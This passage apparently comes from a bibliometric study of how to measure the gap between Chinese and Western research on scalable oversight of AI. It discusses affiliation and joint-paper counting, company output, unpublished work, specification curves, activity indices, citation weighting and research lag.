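ETO assigns an article to a country based on the employer named on it, regardless of where the author was born. Papers by a researcher from Wuhan count for the United States while she works at Stanford, and her new papers count for China if she moves to Tsinghua.

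Assigning papers by employer hides a lot of Chinese-born researchers' work, which matters to readers who want to know about a gap in talent. Counting by origin would require biographical information on every author. Surnames are a poor substitute, since many people with Chinese surnames come from Singapore, Malaysia, Canada or the United States. An author's employer is also more relevant to what institutions in China fund and supervise.

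#### Interns with two affiliations

Doctoral students often do research during an internship and list both the university and the company as affiliations. ETO's corpus can link one author to several organisations, so under whole counting one intern can give both the university and the company full credit for a paper.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) count only one affiliation per author. They give priority to the 11 American companies and universities in their study, and otherwise use the first affiliation listed. A student who lists Tsinghua first and Microsoft second would count as a Microsoft author. This is reasonable for a study of those 11 institutions, but in a comparison with China it would shift credit to the American side.

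Another option is to split the author's share equally between the two institutions. If one of the three university authors in the six-author example is also an intern at the Chinese company, the university's credit falls from 0.50 to 0.42 and the company's rises from 0.17 to 0.25. China's total stays at 0.67. If the internship is at Microsoft Research Asia instead, and the team assigns companies to countries by ownership, China's total falls to 0.58.

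Interns can also turn an academic paper into a joint one. Yamauchi and Katsurai classify a paper as joint if it lists at least one academic and one company affiliation, so one student who lists both is enough.

### Papers by universities and companies together

Joint papers are a particular problem in judging whether Chinese *academic* research on oversight lags behind Western academic research. An analyst can exclude them, split them or count them in full.

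Suppose China and the West have each produced 100 oversight papers, in the following invented proportions.

| | China | West |
|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 40 | 60 |
| Universities and companies | 50 | 20 |
| Companies only | 10 | 20 |
| **Academic total, excluding joint papers** | 40 | 60 |
| **Academic total, counting joint papers as half** | 65 | 70 |
| **Academic total, counting joint papers in full** | 90 | 80 |

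Excluding joint papers puts China a third behind, splitting them puts it slightly behind, and counting them in full puts it 12.5% ahead. The order changes only because China has more joint papers. If both sides had 50 joint papers, China would be behind under all three methods.

Three Chinese papers on critique and weak-to-strong supervision passed all four counting rules. One came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xiaohongshu, another from Renmin University and Tencent, and the third from Alibaba's DAMO Academy. An academic count would include two of these papers if it counted joint papers with companies in full, and none if it excluded them.

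There is a case for including joint papers in full. Around 80% of the joint papers Yamauchi and Katsurai studied have a first author from academia, and the first author usually does most of the writing. Yamauchi and Katsurai also trained a classifier to recognise joint papers by their abstracts, but on a balanced set it was right only 61% of the time, against 49% for random guessing. Company involvement therefore doesn't seem to make papers very different, at least across AI as a whole.

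The argument for excluding joint papers by universities and companies is that a university group that can study oversight only with a company's models and computers may have to stop when the company loses interest. A count without these papers measures how much work universities do without that help.

State-backed laboratories are also hard to classify, because they are neither universities nor companies. Yamauchi and Katsurai treat every organisation that isn't a company as academic, whereas ETO's corpus has separate types for education, companies, non-profit organisations and government. Shanghai AI Lab, which accounts for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database, may or may not count as academic depending on the scheme used.

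#### How common joint papers are

Estimates of how common joint papers are in AI range from about 5% to more than 40%, depending mostly on the part of the field.

Li and colleagues studied 106,622 papers published at 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. The share involving industry collaboration was around 25% at AAAI and IJCAI, and between 40% and 60% in research on the web and information retrieval. At the three main machine-learning conferences, it fell to 11.4% in 2020–2024. In natural language processing, *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports that 72.35% of papers had only academic authors and 2.68% had only industry authors, so about 25% had both. Färber and Tampakis (2024), cited in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026), found that 3,800 of about 77,000 AI papers, or 5%, were joint.

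The estimates for AAAI and IJCAI conflict. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that only 1,919 of 20,549 papers (9.3%) were joint, or 10.7% including papers written by companies alone. The two studies cover different years, but that probably explains only part of the difference. Li and colleagues name IBM Research as a major partner at these conferences, yet IBM is not among Yamauchi and Katsurai's top ten companies, even though the tenth had only 21 papers. Yamauchi and Katsurai may have counted some company laboratories as academic because the registry classifies them as research facilities.

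Oversight papers mostly belong to machine learning and natural language processing, so a sensible first guess is that 11% to 25% of them are joint papers. None of these studies reports separate shares for Chinese and Western papers, which would be needed to tell whether the treatment of joint papers affects the gap.

Eight of the ten academic institutions with the most joint papers in Yamauchi and Katsurai's data are in mainland China, and Alibaba leads Li and colleagues' list for the same conferences with 474 collaborations. At the machine-learning conferences, however, Li and colleagues found no Chinese company among the top 15 industry collaborators. This is indirect evidence that Chinese universities may rely on company partners more than Western ones do in some parts of AI and less in others. But the large numbers of joint papers may simply reflect how many papers Chinese universities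 submit to AAAI and IJCAI.

Strauss and colleagues studied only leading American institutions and found surprisingly little coauthorship between companies and universities. If the same is true of oversight research, excluding joint papers would remove few American papers and could make Chinese academic output look smaller in comparison.

### Company output

ETO publishes company figures for AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024. They follow the same whole-counting rule, so a paper by five people at Tsinghua and one at Tencent counts in full for Tencent.

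| Company | Country | Articles | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | United States | 326 | 99.7 |
| IBM | United States | 241 | 45.0 |
| Tencent | China | 162 | 73.6 |
| Alibaba | China | 125 | 77.9 |
| Baidu | China | 76 | 63.1 |

Of the ten companies with the most articles, six are American, with 1,331 articles between them, and three are Chinese, with 363. The American total is 3.7 times the Chinese one, compared with 1.75 times across all organisations. On ETO's broad definition of AI safety, the American lead therefore seems to be much larger among big companies than among universities.

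The classification of Microsoft Research Asia could also change the ratio. If half of Microsoft's 326 articles came from the lab and counted as Chinese, the ratio would fall from 3.7 to 2.2. The one-half share is hypothetical, and ETO does not say whether Microsoft's total includes the lab.

Excluding company papers from a count would remove some of China's most influential safety research. Articles from Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu average 63 to 78 citations each, around twice the Chinese average of 35.5.

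ETO's ranking is a poor guide to who does oversight research. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten, although much of the Western work on critique, weak-to-strong generalization and human tests of oversight came from them. A company with 240 articles on fairness and robustness and none on oversight can rank above a small laboratory that shaped the oversight field with a few papers.

#### Companies and universities in the United States

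Strauss and colleagues compare corporate and academic research more directly, but only within the United States. They cover five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The study includes no Chinese institutions, so it cannot measure a gap between China and the West.

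The study shows how much Western research an academic-only count could miss. Among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, the researchers identified 1,178 on safety and reliability, 795 academic and 383 corporate. Dividing credit by author reduced the sample by about two fifths. On that basis, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'.

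Counting papers understates the companies' influence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. That category includes bias and privacy, but the companies' citations came mainly from alignment and from testing and evaluation, which would cover most oversight research.

### Work that companies do not publish

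Paper counts exclude research that companies do not publish. ETO warns that commercial research may never be made public and that it cannot know how much of this unpublished work exists.

Some public research is hard to count. Strauss and colleagues found that OpenAlex, a large open database of research, omits papers that appear only on company websites and contained no papers from Anthropic, so they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' own sites. OpenAlex is one of five sources for ETO's corpus, and the others would include papers that Anthropic also posted as preprints. Research that exists only as a web page would still be missing. Other oversight results, such as DeepSeek's on reward modelling, appear within long reports on new models.

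The measured gap is smaller than the true gap if Western groups publish a smaller share of their work than Chinese groups do, and larger if they publish a greater share. Suppose a search finds 100 Western oversight papers and 50 Chinese ones, a ratio of 2. If Western groups publish 60% of their oversight research and Chinese groups publish 80%, the true totals are about 167 and 63, a ratio of 2.7. If the percentages are reversed, the totals are about 125 and 83, a ratio of 1.5.

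A little evidence suggests that Western companies have become more secretive. Strauss and colleagues found signs of a general fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that DeepMind may be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons, but they also point to its shift from pure research towards the Gemini product. If DeepMind held back oversight research as well, a count of papers would understate the Western lead.

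No comparable evidence seems to exist for Chinese companies. Some of them release model weights openly, and Jin and colleagues report that Alibaba did so for more than 100 Qwen 2.5 models in 2024. A company can release weights without explaining how it supervised the training, so these releases don't show that Chinese companies publish more of their oversight research. The available evidence suggests that part of a Western lead is in unpublished work, but this evidence comes mostly from one company and concerns AI research in general.

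## One set of papers counted under different rules

The simplest way to see how much each choice of rule matters is to apply every inclusion rule and credit rule to the same papers. The twelve papers compared here were hand-picked, six from Chinese institutions and six from Western ones. Because the equal split is deliberate, the counts can show how sensitive a comparison is to its rules, but they can't be used to estimate the real gap.

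Ten of the papers have appeared in earlier sections. The other two are both about critics.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, trained Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to find and correct errors in solutions to mathematics and science problems. Without help, the model tended to approve wrong solutions. The researchers therefore showed it a correct solution to each problem while it wrote its training critiques, and kept only critiques whose corrections passed a further check by the model. Once trained, the model works without seeing a correct solution. Its success rate rose from 39.7% to 50.0% on deliberately wrong solutions, but only from 61.7% to 62.9% on its own solutions.

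In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model with 3.8 billion parameters critiqued answers from a model with 14 billion, which then revised them. On graduate-level science questions, the larger model got at least one of 16 attempts right 83.8% of the time alone and 90.4% of the time with the critic. On an instruction-following test, the figure rose from 77.8% to 90.8%. It still reached 88.0% when the researchers reused critiques chosen, where possible, because they had led the model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Most of the gain on that test therefore seems to come from the chance to revise, whatever the critique says. On the science questions, the bad critiques eliminated the gain.

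### The twelve papers coded

The setting column follows the stricter reading, which requires the main experiment to depend on the overseer being at a disadvantage. "Academic" covers every organisation that isn't a company, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Shanghai AI Lab.

| Paper | Subject | Affiliations | Term | Aim | Setting | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | | | | | | |
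| Wen and colleagues | Critiques of critiques | Joint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yang, Shen and colleagues | Hidden mistakes | Joint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yang, Ma and Liu | Weak-to-strong reasoning | Academic | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | Self-trained critic | Joint | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek's reward model | Joint | Arguable | Arguable | No | Yes |
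| Shao and colleagues | DeepSeek's proof checker | Company | No | No | No | Yes |
| **West** | | | | | | |
| Bowman and colleagues | People helped by a chatbot | Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Burns and colleagues | Weak-to-strong generalization | Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| McAleese and colleagues | Critic for code | Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Weak judges | Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
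| Jin and colleagues | Weak critics | Academic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | J1, a model judge | Company | No | No | No | Yes |

The paper by Tang and colleagues opens with the problem of giving feedback on tasks that people struggle to evaluate, so it passes the aim rule. It fails the strict setting rule because the experiment doesn't depend on the critic being weaker than the model it reviews.

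The setting code for Jin and colleagues is debatable because the training part of their work keeps a critique only if it leads to a correct answer, which requires knowing the correct answers. The paper passes because the small critic in the first experiment works without help from known answers.

"Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models" (Bowman et al.) does not count under the technique rule because its participants only chatted with an assistant. The rule is the broadest of the four, yet it excludes this paper, whose definition most of the field cites.

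### How the totals change

Each cell in the next table gives the Chinese count first and the Western count second. The term and aim rules share rows because they happen to select the same papers here.

| Inclusion rule | All papers | Academic, joint papers in full | Academic, joint papers as half | Academic, no joint papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term or aim, arguable papers out | 3–5 | 3–1 | 1.5–1 | 0–1 |
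| Term or aim, arguable papers in | 5–5 | 5–1 | 3–1 | 1–1 |
| Setting, strict reading | 3–5 | 3–1 | 2–1 | 1–1 |
| Setting, literal reading | 6–6 | 5–1 | 3–1 | 1–1 |
| Technique | 6–5 | 5–1 | 3–1 | 1–1 |

With all papers included, the result ranges from a Western lead of two to a Chinese lead of one. Four Chinese papers account for most of the variation. Two of them, on weak-to-strong reasoning and DeepSeek's reward model, erase the Western lead under the term and aim rules if a reader accepts passing remarks about oversight. DeepSeek's proof checker counts only under the technique rule or the literal reading of the setting rule. The self-trained critic passes the term and aim rules but fails the strict setting rule, while the weak-to-strong reasoning paper does roughly the reverse. The Chinese total is therefore 3 under both the term and aim rules and the strict setting rule, but the three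 papers differ.

The Western codes hardly vary, since five of the six papers pass all three of the term, aim and setting rules. This reflects the choice of papers more than it reflects Western research. J1 is the only Western paper presented purely as capability work, so the set leans towards showing a Western lead. If two more papers like J1 replaced two of the landmark studies, the strict setting rule would give 3–3.

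#### Reading only the abstract

McAleese and colleagues use "scalable oversight" in their introduction but not in their abstract, as do Tang and colleagues. Burns and colleagues use "superalignment" in their introduction but not in their abstract. A search of titles and abstracts for those two terms would therefore miss all three papers, including both from OpenAI, and the count would fall from 3–5 to 2–3.

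Adding "weak-to-strong" to the search terms restores the paper by Burns and colleagues and adds the Chinese paper on weak-to-strong reasoning, bringing the count to 3–4. Spelling also matters, since *EnsemW2S* (2025) hyphenates "super-alignment".

#### Dividing the credit

Whole and fractional counting give the same country totals because none of the twelve papers has authors in both China and the West. In a real sample, third countries would also affect fractional counts. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), for example, acknowledges both Chinese and Singaporean public funding. If its authors are split between the two countries, fractional counting would lower China's total without raising the West's.

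Restricting the count to academic work has the largest effect. Under the strict setting rule, a Western lead of 5–3 becomes a Chinese lead of 3–1 if joint papers count in full, because four of the five Western papers come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of the three Chinese papers are joint, so excluding them leaves a tie at one each.

Counting each joint paper as half usually, but not always, gives a similar result to dividing the credit by author. Four of the eight authors on the paper about critiques of critiques work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so its academic share is half, as is that of the self-trained critic paper. For DeepSeek's reward model, two authors are at Tsinghua University and one lists both Tsinghua and DeepSeek, so the academic share is 2.5 out of 8, or 0.31. One author of the proof-checker paper worked on it as an intern but lists only DeepSeek,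 so dividing the credit by author gives none to a university.

The self-trained critic paper has eleven authors, five of whom list the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. If a program misclassified this as a Hong Kong address, China would still get full credit under whole counting because the paper also lists Alibaba. Under fractional counting, which divides each author's share among their affiliations, about 30% of the paper's credit would move to Hong Kong.

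#### Choosing different papers

The choice of papers can matter more than the inclusion rule. Earlier sections include codings for four more Chinese papers (JudgeLM, CHERRL, *Aligner* and the DAMO Academy study of debate), which brings the total to ten. Five of the ten pass the strict setting rule, so the Chinese count in a set of six could be anything from 1 to 5, while the Western count stays at 5. "Six Chinese papers on oversight techniques" would accurately describe any of these sets.

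### Specification curves

A full study would select its papers by a fixed procedure and report the gap under every reasonable combination of rules. Researchers call this a multiverse analysis, and its results are usually shown as a specification curve. A specification is one complete set of choices, such as "setting rule, fractional counting, preprints included". The upper panel arranges the results from smallest to largest, and the lower panel marks the choices behind each one. Readers can then see whether the large gaps occur mostly under one rule, such as the term rule.

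The method is meant to stop researchers from running many analyses and publishing only the most striking results. *Specification analysis for technology use and teenager well-being* (2022) discusses a well-known application, in which the estimated association between technology use and well-being varied considerably with the outcome, the measure of technology use and the group of teenagers.

*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), for example, re-estimates its main coefficient under 200 specifications, which vary the controls, the sample, the weights and the treatment of extreme values. The coefficient is negative in 198 of them, but its size varies widely, with a median of −0.533 and a range from −1.513 to 0.097. The paper does not count how many results are statistically significant, because the specifications overlap heavily and are not independent tests.

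The same caution applies to the twelve papers. Treating the term and aim rules separately gives seven versions of the inclusion rule, and combining these with four ways of handling companies gives 28 specifications. China leads in 15, the West leads in 5, and 8 are ties. This split doesn't show that China leads overall, because three of the four ways of handling companies restrict the count to academic work, and so measure something different, and the term and aim rules count the same papers twice. Among the seven specifications that include all papers, the West leads in three, China leads in one, and three are ties.

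Academic output should therefore have its own curve. For the same reason, a single median gap across all specifications would be hard to interpret. *Specification analysis for technology use and teenager well-being* makes the related argument that the formal test often used with the curve can lead to invalid conclusions because it tests the median effect.

Combining four inclusion rules, two treatments of arguable papers, two search queries, three classifiers, three ways of dividing credit, two ways of assigning Microsoft Research Asia and two policies on preprints gives 576 specifications. Each further yes-or-no choice doubles the total. *IPMAN* (2026) notes that Simonsohn and colleagues, who proposed the specification curve, had 1,728 specifications in one example and plotted only 250 of them. It reports that even with 144, it is barely possible to match up the plot's two panels.

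Varying the classifier is worth the added complexity because different language models can label the same documents differently. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) does this for a computational social science study. Its 960 combinations cover older machine-learning classifiers, specially trained language models and general-purpose ones.

Some credit rules may be safe to drop. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* compares full counting with six alternatives, including crediting only the first or the corresponding author. Countries' publication totals fell by similar amounts under all six alternatives. This result covers science as a whole, so a study of oversight research should first check it on a sample of oversight papers.

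### Output relative to all AI research

So far the comparison has been between numbers of papers. The activity index measures emphasis instead. *Multi-Affiliated Authors Behave Differently across Fields and Host Country Preferences* (2023) traces it to a 1977 paper by Frame. For scalable oversight, it would be:

activity index = share of the world's oversight papers / share of the world's AI papers

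An index of 1 means that a country gives oversight the same weight as the world does on average, and an index of 0.5 means half that weight.

Nobody has the worldwide oversight counts that this formula needs, but ETO publishes figures for both AI safety and AI as a whole for 2019 to 2024. China has 12% of the safety articles and 25% of all AI articles, so its index is 12/25, or 0.48. The American index is 21/14, or 1.5. The table gives the same calculation for other countries, using article counts and a world average of about 3%.

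| Country | AI safety articles | All AI articles | Safety as share of AI | Activity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 1.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% | 1.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% | 1.1 |
| Japan | 931 | 57,389 | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 1.2% | 0.4 |

The gap is much larger when safety research is measured as a share of each country's AI research. The United States published 1.75 times as many safety articles as China, but safety's share of American AI research is 3.1 times its share of Chinese AI research. China's index is low, but Japan's is about the same and India's is lower.

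ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that 25% of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 had Chinese authors and 18% had American ones. Dividing the safety shares for those years by these figures gives an index of 0.48 for China and 2.2 for the United States. The Chinese index is the same in the later period. The American index is lower, probably in large part because ETO changed its methods, so the fall is poor evidence of a trend.

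#### Where the low index comes from

The national figures average over large differences between institutions. Safety makes up 4.1% of the AI articles from Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu combined, nearly three times the Chinese average. The share for Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia is 7.4%, which is 1.8 times that of the three Chinese companies, compared with a national ratio of 3.1.

Some universities are closer still. Safety accounts for 3.7% of Tsinghua's highly cited AI articles, compared with 4.3% at Stanford and 4.2% at MIT. At the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which publishes more AI research than any other organisation, the share is only 1.6%. China's low index therefore seems to come less from its best-known AI companies and Tsinghua than from the large volume of other Chinese AI research.

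The gap in emphasis depends on which papers are in the denominator. ETO finds that Chinese researchers focus more than American ones on robotics and especially computer vision. Most oversight research concerns language models, so publishing many computer vision papers is weak evidence that a country neglects oversight. Papers on language models would make a fairer denominator. ETO describes the American lead in natural language processing as slight. If the two countries published equal numbers of articles in that field, the gap in emphasis would equal the gap in safety articles, 1.75 instead of 3.1.

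#### Limits of the index

A country's index can fall even while its oversight research grows, if the rest of its AI research grows faster. The maximum possible index is also lower for countries that produce more of the world's AI papers. A country with 25% of them can't score above 4, even if it writes every oversight paper, while one with 14% could reach about 7. *A new bibliometric approach to assess the scientific specialization of regions* (2018) reports that Rousseau and Yang found theoretical problems in the index's mathematical structure. Dividing the American index by the Chinese one avoids some of these problems, because the world totals cancel out and leave only the share of each country's AI research that is about safety.

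### Weighting papers by citations

A simple count gives a landmark study the same weight as a paper that nobody reads. Citation weighting instead gives each paper a score based on how often other papers cite it. *Academic collaboration rates and citation associations vary substantially between countries and fields* (2019) explains the usual way to adjust for a paper's age and subject, which is to divide its citations by the average for its field and year. If an oversight paper from 2023 has 60 citations and the average is 20, it scores 3. A 2025 paper with 6 citations scores 1.5 if the average for that year is 4.

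A rough calculation without this adjustment, multiplying ETO's article counts by average citations, gives American safety research about 569,000 citations and Chinese safety research about 240,000, a ratio of 2.4. Citation weighting therefore widens the gap in output but narrows the gap in emphasis. Safety receives 6.4% of all citations to American AI articles and 2.3% of those to Chinese ones, a ratio of 2.7, compared with 3.1 without weighting. The gap in emphasis narrows because Chinese safety articles attract 59% more citations than the average Chinese AI article, while American safety articles attract 42% more than the American average.

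*A new bibliometric approach to assess the scientific specialization of regions* combines both ideas in an index that weights each paper by its normalised impact. It then takes the logarithm of the ratio and rescales it to run from −100 to 100. Half the expected emphasis scores −60 and twice scores 60, so equal degrees of neglect and specialisation are equally far from zero.

Citation weighting is risky in a field as small as scalable oversight. Suppose China and the West each have five papers. All the Chinese papers and four of the Western ones score 1, and the fifth Western paper scores 16. The West then leads by 20 to 5 because of a single paper. Citation weighting also favors whoever named a problem first. Wen et al. and Tang et al. both cite Bowman et al. in their opening paragraphs, as newcomers to the field generally do, and such citations would add to the Western total however good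 the newer work is.

### Measuring the time lag

The most detailed historical example of measuring lag is *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2019), from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Ish, Lohn and Curriden searched the Scopus database for 64 AI keywords and counted the papers from each country that matched each keyword every year up to 2018.

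The lag for a keyword is the number of years China took to match the American output of a given year. In 1987, for example, American institutions published 75 papers on neural networks. China first reached that level in 1993, with 220 papers, so the lag for 1987 was six years. The average lag across the keywords shrank by about 0.6 years each year and reached zero around mid-2011.

China's total output had caught up three years earlier, in mid-2008. Ish and colleagues attribute the difference to China's heavy focus on neural networks during its early growth. Papers on that one popular topic raised the total quickly while China still trailed on many other keywords. Scalable oversight could show the same pattern if Chinese groups published many papers on critics and few on debate.

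The RAND researchers also compared the mix of topics using total variation distance, which adds up the differences between two countries' topic shares and divides by two. Suppose Western oversight research were 40% debate, 30% critique and 30% weak-to-strong training, and the Chinese shares were 10%, 40% and 50%. The differences are 30, 10 and 20 points, so the distance is 30%. The distance ranges from 0% for identical mixes to 100% for mixes with no topic in common.

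Comparing different years with this measure can reveal a lag in topics, regardless of volume. In the 2000s, China's mix of AI topics was more like the American mix of the 1990s than that of the 2000s. After 2010, the two countries' mixes became more similar. Ish and colleagues add that a lag in topics doesn't show that Chinese research was less effective.

Their averages leave out keywords on which China had not matched the American figure by 2018, which makes the lag look shorter than it was. The same weakness would affect a study of oversight. The keywords came from recent conferences and software popular in the United States, and the search covered only English. A search for the Chinese term for "machine learning" on the Chinese database CNKI returned 10,733 papers, while a search for the English term on Scopus returned 4,365 Chinese papers.

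Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong generalization in 2023, and the Chinese papers on hidden mistakes and weak-to-strong reasoning both followed in 2024. The first Chinese response therefore came at most one calendar year later, before the DAMO Academy paper of January 2025.

The time to an equal volume of work could be much longer, and measuring it requires yearly counts, which also depend on the inclusion rule. If Chinese groups began testing weak overseers two years before they used the term "scalable oversight", a rule that requires the term would date the start of their work two years too late.
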